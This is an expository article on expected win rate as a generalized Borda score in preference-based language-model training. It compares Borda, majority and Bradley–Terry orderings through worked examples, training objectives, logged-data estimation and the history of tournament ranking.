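# Expected Win Rate and the Generalized Borda Score

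## Preference probabilities and three ways to order responses

The expected win rate of a response is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to another response drawn at random from some fixed source. People who train language models on human judgements use it to compare responses and whole models. Voting theorists know the same quantity as the Borda count, a way of scoring candidates in an election. The generalized Borda score extends the count from a short list of candidates to the practically unlimited set of texts that a language model can produce. Almost any sensible score gives the same order when everyone agrees about which responses are good, but the choice of score can change which response ranks first when people disagree.

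A *prompt* is the text that someone gives a language model, and a *response* is a text that the model might return. An *annotator* is a person who reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The *preference probability* P(y ≻ y′) is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers response y to response y′. An annotator who finds them equally good counts as half a vote for each, so P(y ≻ y′) + P(y′ ≻ y) = 1 and P(y ≻ y) = 1/2. These probabilities depend on the prompt, which is held fixed here and omitted from the notation.

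A response's win rate depends on the responses it is compared with. These are drawn from a fixed *sampling distribution*, μ, which might give equal weight to three responses on a list, or might be the output of a language model before any preference training. The generalized Borda score b(y) is the average of P(y ≻ Y′) over Y′ drawn from μ, which is the expected win rate of y. A *policy*, π, is also a distribution over responses, such as a model's output, and its expected win rate is the average of b(y) over responses y drawn from π.

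A preference probability of 0.6 can arise in two ways. All annotators may share one standard and find the call close, so that each would pick y about six times in ten. Or 60% of annotators may firmly prefer y while 40% firmly prefer y′. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that standard training methods assume the first case and treat conflicting answers as noisy observations of one underlying truth. If the annotators actually want different things, fitting a model to their answers settles their disagreement, even if no one intended it to.

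### Why training needs an order

A preference probability describes a pair of responses, but the usual training procedure requires a score for each response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the procedure that Halpern and colleagues survey, developers first collect comparisons and use them to fit a *reward* function r, which assigns these scores. They then adjust the policy to raise its average reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy π₀. At the ideal optimum, the new probability of a response y is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(β r(y)), where β sets how strongly training favors higher rewards. Training therefore multiplies a response's starting probability by a larger factor when its reward is higher.

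A table of pairwise results cannot replace r in that formula. If 60% of annotators prefer A to B, that doesn't determine how probable A should be when C and a thousand paraphrases of B are also available. A score is also useful in practice because annotators see only a tiny share of the possible pairs, and a scoring function can extend their judgements to responses that nobody has compared. Some methods don't use a score. For example, Nash learning from human feedback optimizes a policy directly against the pairwise preferences. But most training uses a reward, and any reward orders the responses.

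### Three orders

The *Borda count* uses a complete ranking of the responses from each annotator. A response earns one point for every response an annotator ranks below it, and responses are ordered by their total points across annotators. With three responses, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none. Expected win rate against a uniform draw from the same list gives the same order, because it is the Borda total on a different scale.

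The *majority order* places y above z when P(y ≻ z) exceeds one half. A majority of 51% has the same effect as one of 99%. A response that beats every other response is a *Condorcet winner*, and one that loses to every other is a *Condorcet loser*. Neither has to exist. Majorities can form a cycle, preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, so the majority order is not always a true ordering.

A *Bradley–Terry reward* comes from an assumption about how preference probabilities arise. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each response has a reward and that only the difference between two rewards matters:

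P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Two responses with equal rewards split the annotators evenly. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response about 73% of the votes, and a gap of 2 gives it about 88%. When the model is true, responses have a natural order by reward. Developers also fit the model to data that no reward could have generated. They choose the rewards that make the recorded answers most probable under the formula, and the result is the *fitted reward*.

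### Borda and Condorcet

The French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, in *On elections by ballot*, proposed his count as a remedy for elections in which each voter names a single candidate. He showed that the candidate with the most votes could be one whom a majority would reject against each rival. In his example of 21 electors, the Borda count and pairwise majorities choose the same winner, and the memoir does not suggest that they could conflict. The Marquis de Condorcet, then secretary of the Paris Academy of Sciences, raised that objection in a book of 1785, where he described the method of an unnamed "celebrated Geometer" and showed that it, too, could go against the majority. In his example of 81 voters, candidate A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, yet B leads A on points by 109 to 101. Barnett, in *The French Connection*, notes that no reply from Borda has come to light.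 The Academy's minutes show that Borda read his memoir on 21 July 1784, a week after Condorcet had announced his book, and claimed to have presented the ideas in 1770; the Academy then printed it in a volume dated 1781. Brian (2008), in *Condorcet and Borda in 1784. Misfits and Documents*, warns against imagining a debate between the two men, finding that they had different ambitions and no evidence of a scientific exchange. Later writers largely developed the argument that now carries their names, and it remains unsettled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* lists Donald Saari and Michael Dummett among those who would elect the Borda winner, and Mathias Risse and Steven Brams among those who would elect Condorcet's.

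### Five annotators and three responses

A smaller example is enough to show that the two orders can differ. Five annotators rank three responses to one prompt. Three of them rank A above B above C, and the other two rank B above C above A. For instance, A might be a blunt answer to a medical question, B a gentle one, and C the same gentle answer with a clumsy ending. All five annotators prefer B to C, but three like the blunt answer best and two like it least.

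A beats both B and C by 3 votes to 2, so it is the Condorcet winner. B beats C by 5 votes to 0, which makes C the Condorcet loser, and the majority order is A, B, C.

Counting points gives a different result. A has three first places and two last places, for 3 × 2 = 6 points. B has two first places and three second places, for 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7 points. C has two second places and three last places, for 2 points. The Borda order is therefore B, A, C.

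| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Majority contests won | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

If μ gives each of the three responses a weight of one third, each response's expected win rate is the average of its row of preference probabilities. These averages are about 0.57 for A, 0.63 for B and 0.30 for C, so B again comes first.

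B loses to A by one vote, but B gets five votes against C and A gets only three, which more than makes up for the loss. A majority contest ignores the margin and counts both 3 to 2 and 5 to 0 as wins.

Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, uses the same pattern of rankings, with groups of 55% and 45%, to argue that votes against C should affect whether A or B is judged better. An annotator who ranks B above C above A has placed another response between B and A, which suggests a stronger preference than a ranking in which B and A are adjacent. If the two dissenting annotators switched to B above A above C, the points would become 8 for A, 7 for B and 0 for C, and A would move into first place even though nobody had changed their mind about A against B. The economist Kenneth Arrow's condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives forbids this kind of reversal,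 and Maskin concludes that the condition is too strict.

His argument requires that an observer who has not seen the rankings be unable to tell the alternatives apart. This is fairly natural for a voting rule that a society adopts before it knows who the candidates will be. It is less natural for samples from a language model, which often contain many near-copies of one answer, as Halpern and colleagues stress. In the medical example, C is nearly a copy of B. Annotators would tend to place C next to B for that reason alone, so we could learn little from its position between B and A about how much they dislike A.

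No Bradley–Terry reward can produce these five rankings. For A to beat B with probability 0.6, the reward of A must exceed that of B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The same is true of A and C, so B and C would have equal rewards and split the annotators evenly, but all five prefer B to C. A developer can still fit a reward to the comparisons, and if every pair appears equally often, the fitted reward puts B first. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems reduce each comparison to its majority verdict before fitting. This orders responses by the number of majority contests they win and puts A first, so a seemingly routine data-cleaning step can change which answer the training favours.

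### An order and the numbers behind it

The example raises the questions of when the order by expected win rate matches the order by a Bradley–Terry reward and when it differs from the majority order.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) contains a theorem that Bradley–Terry fitting combines the views of differing annotators according to the Borda count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that the usual training objectives inherit the Borda count's known failures to follow majorities. If so, a fitted reward may depart from the majority order whenever expected win rate does. How far this applies depends on the theorem's conditions, which assume far more data and far more flexible rewards than any developer has.

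Most results of this kind concern only the order of the responses, and many different sets of numbers produce the same order. Borda noticed this in his own method, which gave last place the value *a*, the place above it *a* + *b*, and the next *a* + 2*b*. He remarked that *a* and *b* could be any numbers (though *b* must be positive). With values of 3, 2 and 1, his 21 electors gave the candidates 47, 42 and 37 points. Counting the votes each candidate won in pairwise contests gave 26, 21 and 16. Each total was lower by 21, one point per elector, so the order and the gaps did not change.

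Borda defended the equal spacing between places by arguing that a ranking alone gives no reason to put the middle candidate closer to the top than to the bottom. A more general rule gives 1 point for first place, w for second and 0 for last, with w between 0 and 1. Among the five annotators, A then has 3 points and B has 2 + 3w, so B leads only if w is greater than one third. Condorcet's 81 voters are a harder case for anyone who wants a scoring rule to respect majorities, because B leads there for every w below 1.

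Rewards that put responses in the same order can also lead to very different models. For example, doubling the rewards of three responses from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 keeps their order but raises the Bradley–Terry probability that the top response beats the middle one from 0.73 to 0.88. The trained policy changes as well. If those two responses started out equally likely and β is 1, training to the optimum makes the top response about 2.7 times as likely as the middle one under the original rewards, and about 7.4 times as likely under the doubled ones.

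## Why the expected win rate is a Borda score

### From points to probabilities

Given a list of m responses, each annotator gives y one Borda point for every response they rank below it. The fraction of annotators who rank y above z is P(y ≻ z), so the average number of points y earns per annotator is the sum of P(y ≻ z) over the other m − 1 responses.

Now let μ be a uniform draw from the same list. Each response comes up with probability 1/m, including y itself, and a comparison of y with itself counts as one half. The expected win rate of y is then

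b(y) = (average Borda points of y + 1/2) / m.

In the five-annotator example, A's 6 points average 1.2 per annotator, so b(A) = 1.7/3, or about 0.567, which matches the average of its row of preference probabilities. The same calculation gives 0.633 for B and 0.300 for C. The two scores rank the responses in the same order because the extra half point and the division by m are the same for every response.

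Some definitions leave out the comparison of a response with itself. *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (2015), which studies how to find the best option from noisy pairwise comparisons, defines the Borda winner as the option most likely to beat one drawn uniformly at random from the *remaining* options. The divisor is then m − 1, and the three scores become 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. Their order doesn't change.

With unequal weights, counting self-comparisons can change which response ranks higher. Suppose μ draws A 25% of the time, B 60% and C 15%. With self-comparisons, A scores 0.575 and B scores 0.550. Without them, A scores 0.600 and B scores 0.625, because self-comparisons made up 60% of B's comparisons. The rest of the derivation keeps self-comparisons because it relies on every response being compared with the same μ.

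### Other sampling distributions

For a general μ on a list, the weight μ(y′) replaces 1/m, and b(y) is the sum of μ(y′) P(y ≻ y′) over all y′. If μ spreads its probability over a continuum, an integral replaces the sum:

b(y) = ∫ P(y ≻ y′) μ(dy′).

The expected win rate is still a Borda count, but it adds up probability instead of counting responses. If each annotator can rank all the responses, an annotator's score for y is the share of μ ranked below y, plus half the share tied with it. This is roughly y's percentile among draws from μ. If one annotator would place y above 90% of a model's outputs and another would place it above 30%, their average score is 0.6. Averaging over all annotators gives b(y), provided that the annotator and the opponent are chosen independently. The formula uses only P, so it also applies when annotators have no complete ranking.

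Researchers who study *dueling bandits*, in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and observes which one wins, already use versions of this score. *Kernelized Offline Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2023) defines a "contextual Borda function" for each context, using a uniform draw from the action space. In *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion*, Suk and Agarwal (2024) allow any weights on K options. Their weighted Borda score is the sum above, which is the generalized Borda score for a finite set of responses.

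The weights can change the order. In the five-annotator example, B's win rate against C is 0.4 higher than A's, while A's win rate against each of the other two opponents is 0.1 higher than B's. B therefore ranks above A exactly when μ gives C more than 20% of the weight.

| Weights on A, B, C | b(A) | b(B) | b(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.567 | 0.633 | 0.300 |
| 0.25, 0.60, 0.15 | 0.575 | 0.550 | 0.175 |
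| 1, 0, 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.500 |

The third row puts all the weight on the Condorcet winner. Suk and Agarwal use this choice to bring the search for a Condorcet winner into the Borda framework, since each option's score is then its probability of beating that winner. The winner comes first with a score of one half, but B and C tie even though all five annotators prefer B to C. This choice also requires knowing the winner, so their algorithm has to estimate the weights as it runs.

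If the weights are fixed in advance, a Condorcet winner may not have the highest score. For any μ that gives each of three responses some weight, *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) constructs preferences where this happens.

### The win rate of a policy

The win rate of a policy π involves two random draws. Let Y come from π and let Y′ come independently from μ. Averaging P(Y ≻ Y′) over both draws gives

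W(π, μ) = ∫ [ ∫ P(y ≻ y′) μ(dy′) ] π(dy) = ∫ b(y) π(dy),

because the inner integral is b(y), so the win rate of a policy is the average score of its responses. It would make no difference to average over Y first, since P always lies between 0 and 1 and Fubini's theorem lets bounded integrals of this kind change places. (P must also be measurable, a technical condition that any realistic set of preferences meets.)

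If a policy returns A half the time and B half the time, its win rate against the uniform draw is (0.567 + 0.633)/2 = 0.6. More generally, mixing two policies mixes their win rates in the same proportions, so W is linear in π. Two policies with the same average b have the same win rate, even if one always gives mediocre answers and the other alternates between excellent and terrible ones. Without a penalty, a policy maximizes W by putting all its probability on the response with the highest b, or by splitting it in any way among responses that tie for the highest.

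Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, derive the win rate from linearity. They require an evaluation to increase with the preference probability when it compares two fixed responses. They also require the evaluation of a mixture of policies, prompts or opponents to be the weighted average of the evaluations of its parts. They prove that only averages of h(P(y ≻ y′)), for some strictly increasing function h, meet both requirements. The generalized Borda score is the case h(p) = p, but the theorem doesn't favor that case over others. If h is the log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), a response's score becomes infinite once annotators are unanimous about it, as they are about B against C. The averaging requirement is also debatable, since someone who cares about variety or about avoiding the worst answers would want an evaluation that isn't linear in π.

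### Why the opponent has to stay fixed

W is linear in π only if μ stays fixed as π changes. If each policy is instead compared with itself, both responses come from π, so swapping their labels leaves the average unchanged. But because P(y ≻ y′) + P(y′ ≻ y) = 1, the swap also turns W(π, π) into 1 − W(π, π), so W(π, π) must be 0.5. A model that always returns B and a model that always returns C both score 0.5 against themselves. A developer who measured each new version this way could not tell whether it had improved.

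By the same argument, the average of b over μ is one half, which is a useful check on a calculation. For the uniform draw, (0.567 + 0.633 + 0.300)/3 = 0.5.

Some training methods deliberately let the opponent change. Zhang and Ranganath describe a family of games, including Nash learning from human feedback, in which the opponent is also trained to raise its own win rate. In such a game, a response's score changes with the opponent. In the five-annotator example, the game settles when both sides always return A, the response that neither of the others can beat by majority, whereas training against a fixed uniform draw favors B.

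### Continuous spaces of responses

Finite texts can be put in a single list, and a language model can give each of them a positive probability. A continuous space better describes images, or texts represented by numerical features. The identities above also hold in a continuous space, but some reasoning that works for finite lists does not.

In a continuous space, a single response can have probability zero, as 0.3 does under a uniform draw from the interval between 0 and 1. Its score b(0.3) still has a definite value because it averages over the opponents of 0.3, however rarely 0.3 itself is drawn. Comparing 0.3 with itself has zero weight in this average, so the score is the same whether or not a definition includes that comparison.

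The score is also defined for responses that μ never produces, as long as annotators could compare them with responses it does produce. If μ returns B and C half the time each, b(A) is 0.6, even though A never appears as an opponent.

A response's score b does not change when preferences change only against a set of opponents that μ draws with probability zero. If every annotator came to prefer one response, y₀, to everything else in the interval, y₀ would be the Condorcet winner and its score would be 1. The other responses would keep their scores, because a smooth μ draws y₀ with probability zero. A policy that also spreads its probability smoothly would keep the same win rate, and only a policy that returned y₀ with positive probability would gain from the change. The majority order does depend on these preferences, and it would place y₀ above every other response.

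A best response may not exist at all. Let the responses be the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, let each number be its own Bradley–Terry reward, and let μ be uniform. Integrating the logistic function gives

b(y) = ln(1 + e^y) − ln(1 + e^(y−1)),

which rises from about 0.380 near 0 to about 0.620 near 1. No response reaches the upper limit, because the number halfway between y and 1 always has a higher score than y. Adding the endpoint 1 solves the problem.

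*Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) rules out such cases by assuming that the reward is continuous and that the space is compact, which for an interval means that it includes its endpoints. A continuous function on a compact space always reaches its maximum. On such a space, b also reaches its maximum whenever P(y ≻ y′) varies continuously with y, because an average of bounded continuous functions is continuous.

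### Training on the score

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed a family of training objectives that use preference probabilities directly. Each applies a non-decreasing function Ψ to the preference probability, averages the result over Y from π and Y′ from μ, and subtracts the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy. When Ψ is the identity, which leaves the probability as it is, the objective is

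J(π) = ∫ b(y) π(dy) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, usually the starting policy π₀, and τ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses y drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. Azar and colleagues note that a developer could optimize J with ordinary reinforcement learning by using b(y) as the reward. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes the aim as optimizing the preference probabilities against a fixed policy, "rather than a proxy reward".

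The optimum has the same form as the one for a fitted reward, with b as the reward and 1/τ in place of β. To derive it on a finite list, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(b(y)/τ) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives b(y) = τ ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + τ ln Z. Putting this expression for b into J cancels the terms in π_ref and leaves

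J(π) = τ ln Z − τ KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum.

Azar and colleagues prove this for finite sets. The same steps work in a continuous space with integrals in place of sums, because b lies between 0 and 1, so Z lies between 1 and e^(1/τ). The penalized problem has an optimum even on the open interval, where no best response exists. The optimum spreads probability over the whole interval, with more of it near 1.

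Dividing π*(y) by π_ref(y) gives exp(b(y)/τ)/Z, which increases with b(y). The highest-scoring response may still not be the most common. Suppose the reference policy returns A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, with μ uniform and τ = 0.2. At the optimum, the shares of A, B and C are about 64%, 30% and 6%. B has the highest score, and its share grows by half while A's grows by about 7%, but A is still more than twice as common as B.

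Azar and colleagues chose the identity for Ψ because it keeps the penalty effective when annotators agree completely. If there are two responses, everyone prefers the first, and μ and π_ref are uniform, then the scores are 3/4 and 1/4. The optimal policy therefore returns the first response with probability σ(0.5/τ), or about 62% when τ = 1. With the log-odds as Ψ, the gap between the two responses' scores is infinite, so the optimal policy always returns the first one, however strong the penalty is.

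The formula also shows that a developer can reverse a ranking by updating μ between rounds. With a uniform μ, a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.2 again, the trained policy returns A about 38% of the time, B 52% and C 10%. If this policy becomes the new μ, C's share falls below the 20% required for B to outscore A. A now scores 0.562 and B scores 0.512, so the second round favors A over B even though the annotators' preferences haven't changed.

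### Learning the score from single verdicts

Estimating b separately for a huge number of responses would take too many annotations. Azar and colleagues avoid this with a loss function they call identity policy optimization. If g(y) = ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)), then at the optimum g(y) − g(y′) equals (b(y) − b(y′))/τ for every pair of responses. They draw y and y′ from μ and have one annotator choose between them. They set I = 1 if y wins and I = 0 if y′ wins, then penalize the squared difference between g(y) − g(y′) and I/τ.

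In the squared loss, a single yes-or-no verdict I can stand in for b(y) − b(y′), the difference between two averages. When the square is expanded, the only term that involves both the verdict and the policy is the product of I and g(y) − g(y′). Averaging I over the opponents of y gives b(y), and averaging it over the opponents of y′ gives 1 − b(y′), so the product averages to the mean of g(y)(2b(y) − 1) over μ. Using b(y) − b(y′) in place of I gives the same mean, because b averages one half over μ. The two losses therefore differ only by a constant, and both have their minimum at π*. This argument requires both responses to be drawn independently from the same μ.

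It also requires μ to cover the responses that the policy can return. Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses, where π_ref returns all three equally often and μ returns only the first two. The loss fixes the ratio between the probabilities of the first two responses but doesn't constrain the probability of the third, so infinitely many policies minimize it. The objective J still has a single optimum because b has a value for the third response, but the comparisons contain no information about that value.

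Zhang and Ranganath therefore count J, but not the squared loss derived from it, among the methods that optimize a win rate. They also find that optimizing a win rate directly works less well in practice than theory suggests, which they attribute to the difficulty of the optimization.

### Estimating the win rate from logged comparisons

None of these formulas assumes that a reward generated the preferences, and b can be measured without one. A developer can estimate b(y) by pairing y with fresh draws from μ, showing each pair to a random annotator and recording how often y wins. *Sparse Dueling Bandits* describes the same procedure for a uniform opponent. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to rankings of whole models, defining the ranking target directly from the preference probabilities. The average win rate is one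 option for the target, and Bradley–Terry-type scores are a special case.

Logged data are harder to use because the responses in the log may come from an older policy. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* that such data can still identify the win rate without the Bradley–Terry assumption. A quantity is *identified* if the distribution of the data determines its value.

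The simplest case has a first response from an old policy π₁ and an independent second response from μ. Weight each verdict by π(y)/π₁(y), where y is the first response. In the average, π₁ cancels:

∫∫ π₁(dy) μ(dy′) · [π(y)/π₁(y)] · P(y ≻ y′) = W(π, μ).

This works only if π₁ could have produced every response that π can return. If the second response came from a distribution other than μ, it needs a similar weight too.

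It also matters whether the two responses are independent given the prompt. Suppose a log contains only comparisons of A with B and of A with C. B and C would each win 40% of their recorded comparisons and look equally good, although all five annotators prefer B to C. Schweisthal and colleagues note that without independence, the correct weights generally depend on how the log paired the responses, which cannot be determined from separate samples of each source.

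Their estimator can still use a Bradley–Terry model. It starts with the model's predicted preferences and adds a weighted average of the prediction errors in the log. With correct weights, this addition removes the bias of a wrong model. They designed the estimator for *best-of-N* policies, which generate N responses and return the one that a scoring function rates highest. For these policies, the weight depends only on where a response's score ranks among the old policy's outputs, and never exceeds N.

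In a simulation with N = 256 and deliberately faulty reward predictions, the predictions alone missed the true value by 0.369 on average, and the corrected estimate missed by 0.003. The simulation gave each response its own reward instead of using pairwise verdicts, so it tests the correction but not the win-rate version. Even when the value is identified, the estimate can be imprecise. On a set of 3,973 school mathematics problems, weighting at N = 256 reduced the effective sample size to only about 25, because few logged responses resembled the ones the new policy would choose.

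## When one reward generates the preferences

Suppose a single reward r generates the annotators' preferences, so that P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)) for every pair of responses. The generalized Borda score then ranks responses in the same order as the reward, whatever the sampling distribution μ.

To prove this, substitute the model into the definition of b:

b(y) = ∫ σ(r(y) − r(y′)) μ(dy′) = f(r(y)), where f(t) = ∫ σ(t − r(y′)) μ(dy′).

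The response y affects b(y) only through its reward r(y). If two rewards satisfy s < t, then σ(t − r(y′)) > σ(s − r(y′)) for every opponent y′, because σ is strictly increasing. Averaging over opponents preserves this strict inequality, so f(s) < f(t). Therefore b(y) > b(z) exactly when r(y) > r(z).

The proof holds even if μ can't produce y or z. A different μ gives a different f, but f is always strictly increasing. A developer could therefore draw every opponent from an old, weak model and still rank two new responses correctly, given enough comparisons.

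### The score as a percentile

The logistic function is also the distribution function of a random quantity. A draw L from the standard logistic distribution falls below t with probability σ(t). If R is the reward of an opponent drawn from μ, and L is independent of R, then

f(t) = Pr(R + L ≤ t).

b(y) is the probability that an opponent's reward plus logistic noise falls below r(y), or equivalently, the percentile of r(y) among opponents' noisy rewards.

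The noise can matter more than the opponents. Its standard deviation is about 1.81. If the opponents' rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, their standard deviation is only about 0.29, so most of the spread in R + L comes from the noise. For these opponents, f is the function already worked out for uniformly spread rewards:

f(t) = ln(1 + e^t) − ln(1 + e^(t−1)).

A response with reward 0 still wins 38% of its comparisons, even though almost every opponent has a higher reward. The table also gives the scores when every opponent has a reward of 2.5.

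| Reward | Score, opponents uniform on 0 to 1 | Score, all opponents at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.380 | 0.076 |
| 1 | 0.620 | 0.182 |
| 2 | 0.814 | 0.378 |
| 3 | 0.922 | 0.622 |

Both columns preserve the order of the rewards, but not their equal spacing. Against the weaker opponents, raising the reward from 0 to 1 adds 0.240 to the score, while raising it from 2 to 3 adds only 0.108. Against the stronger opponents, the same increases add 0.107 and 0.245. The score is most sensitive to reward differences near the opponents' level.

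Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, the statisticians the model is named after, worked with strengths whose logarithms are the rewards used here. In 1952 they advised readers to judge differences on the logarithmic scale, as quoted in *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?*. A reward gap of 1 always means a 73% chance of winning a direct comparison, whereas a gap of 0.1 in b can correspond to different chances.

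The spacing also affects training. Suppose a developer trains on b against the uniform opponents and sets the penalty so that training multiplies the probability of a response with reward 1, relative to one with reward 0, by about 2.7. Training on r with β = 1 applies this same factor at each step from reward 0 to 3. Training on b applies only about 2.2 between rewards 1 and 2 and 1.6 between 2 and 3, so it does less to favor the better of two responses that both already beat most opponents.

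Responses that are far above their opponents are also hard to put in order. Rewards of 6 and 7 score about 0.996 and 0.998 against the uniform opponents. A developer would need roughly 3,200 comparisons of each response before the gap between their scores reached two standard errors. If annotators compared the two responses directly, about 15 comparisons would be enough. The theorem guarantees the right order for any μ, but finding that order can take a very large number of comparisons if μ is poorly chosen.

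### From chess tournaments to reward models

In a round-robin chess tournament, each player meets every other player equally often, and organizers rank the players by games won. This ranking is a Borda count with a uniform μ. *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory*, a 1928 paper by Ernst Zermelo that appeared in English in 2001, opens by describing this practice. Zermelo wanted a method for tournaments in which some pairs play more often than others.

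He gave each player a strength u and assumed that player i beats player j with probability uᵢ/(uᵢ + uⱼ). Writing r for ln u turns this into the Bradley–Terry formula. He then fitted the strengths to the recorded results, just as developers now fit rewards. At the fitted strengths, each player's actual number of wins equals the expected number under the model. In a balanced tournament, the expected number rises with strength. The proof is the same as the one that f is increasing, after adding half a win for an imaginary game against oneself so that every player has the same opponents. Ranking players by wins therefore gives the same order as ranking them by fitted strength.

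Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, explains that this theorem needs results that connect all the players. For any division of the players into two groups, someone in each group must have beaten someone in the other. Otherwise the fitted strengths may not be finite. For instance, if a player won every game, raising that player's strength would always improve the fit. Zermelo's basic model had no draws, but a footnote suggests doubling all wins and losses and counting a draw as one of each, which makes a draw worth half a win.

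Bradley and Terry published the same model in 1952 without citing Zermelo, and Glickman thinks they may not have known of his paper. Lester Ford derived the ranking result again in 1957, apparently unaware of either work. Halpern and colleagues trace the result through restatements by Henry Daniels in 1969 and Thomas Jech in 1983 to a 2009 paper by Lowell Bruce Anderson and colleagues, which explicitly connects it to Borda voting. *Distributional Preference Learning* then brought it to reinforcement learning from human feedback.

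Halpern and colleagues describe the work up to Jech as assuming that a Bradley–Terry model generated the probabilities. Judging by Glickman's account, Zermelo seems to have proved more, since actual and predicted wins match at the fitted strengths even if the results didn't come from such a model.

### Other kinds of noise

The proof used only the fact that σ is strictly increasing. Suppose P(y ≻ y′) = F(r(y) − r(y′)) for some other strictly increasing *link function* F, with F(−t) = 1 − F(t) so that the two probabilities in a pair add up to 1. Then b and r still agree for every μ, by the same steps. The psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 model, for example, uses the normal distribution in place of the logistic. The percentile reading also holds, with noise whose distribution function is F.

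A version of this point settled a small dispute over how to rank tournament players. In 1983, Stephen Goddard objected to the usual method, ranking by number of wins, and proposed an alternative. In reply, *Rankings from Round-Robin Tournaments* describes a general class of models of competition that leads to the usual ranking.

If a normal-noise model is true, the true rewards and the true win rates rank the responses the same way. But a developer who fits that model to actual comparisons may get rewards that rank the responses differently from their observed win rates. Hans Bühlmann and Peter Huber proved in 1963 that, among models in which only the difference between two strengths matters, Zermelo's is the only one whose fitted strengths always rank players by total wins, whatever the tournament's results.

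Careless annotators don't change the order either. Suppose annotators answer according to P a share β of the time and guess at random otherwise. The observed probability is then α + βP, with α = (1 − β)/2, and averaging over opponents turns b into α + βb. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (Akash, Gajane and Singh, 2026) arrives at the same formula without any guessing. In its setting, a learner enters several options into a contest and sees only the winner. To compare two options, the learner fills all the places with copies of those two, so part of the result comes from options competing against their own copies. With four places, β is 2/3, and a true preference probability of 0.9 appears as about 0.77.

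At the other extreme, annotators may make no errors at all. Everyone picks the response with the higher reward, and equal rewards split the vote. Then

b(y) = Pr(R < r(y)) + ½ Pr(R = r(y)),

which is the ordinary percentile of r(y) among the opponents' rewards. The link is now a step, flat on both sides of zero, so the strict agreement can fail. Two responses with different rewards tie when μ gives no probability to the range between their rewards, including the endpoints. Against opponents spread uniformly between 0 and 1, rewards of 1, 2 and 3 all score 1. A better response never scores lower, but the score can stop distinguishing it from a worse one.

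Some inconsistency among annotators is therefore useful. A weak opponent occasionally beats a strong response by luck, but less often when the response has reward 3 than when it has reward 2.

### Ranking policies

Expected win rate and reward rank individual responses in the same order, but they do not necessarily rank policies in the same order. A policy's expected win rate is the average of f(r(Y)) over its responses Y, while its mean reward is the average of r(Y). Because f is curved, one policy can have the higher expected win rate and another the higher mean reward.

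Against the same uniform opponents, a policy that always returns a response with reward 1 wins 0.620 of its comparisons. A policy that returns responses with rewards −2 and 5 equally often has a higher mean reward, 1.5, but its responses score 0.078 and 0.989, so it wins only about 0.533 of its comparisons. A score cannot exceed 1, so the responses with reward 5 cannot make up for the comparisons lost by those with reward −2.

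Spreading a policy's rewards around the same mean can lower or raise its win rate. At rewards higher than every opponent's, f rises more and more slowly, so spread lowers the win rate. For example, a policy always at reward 4 wins 0.970, while one split evenly between 2 and 6 wins 0.905. At rewards lower than every opponent's, f rises faster and faster, so spread raises the win rate. A policy always at −3 wins 0.030, while one split evenly between −5 and −1 wins 0.095.

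The ranking of two policies by win rate can therefore depend on μ, even though the ranking of individual responses cannot. If every opponent response has reward 4, the policy whose responses all have reward 1 wins about 5% of the time. The policy whose responses are split evenly between rewards −2 and 5 wins about 37%, because half of its responses are better than the opponent's. A developer who replaces an old baseline with a stronger one may see two models swap ranks even though neither the models nor the annotators have changed.

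Mean reward and win rate agree on two policies for every μ if, at every threshold, one policy's reward exceeds the threshold at least as often as the other's. This is because that policy then has at least as high an average of every increasing function of reward.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026) constructed such a case in *AnyRank* for robot policies, which are programs that control a robot's movements. Each trial earns a score between 0 and 1, with partial credit for completing parts of a task, and the higher-scoring of two trials wins.

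| Policy | Score on a trial | Mean score | Win rate against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 in 30% of trials, otherwise 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Erratic | 1 in 70% of trials, otherwise 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Steady | 0.8 or 0.9, equally often | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The steady policy has the highest mean but loses to the erratic one whenever the erratic one scores 1, which happens 70% of the time. The erratic policy also has a 70% win rate against the weak one, counting each tie as half a win. It wins outright in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs and ties in another 42%.

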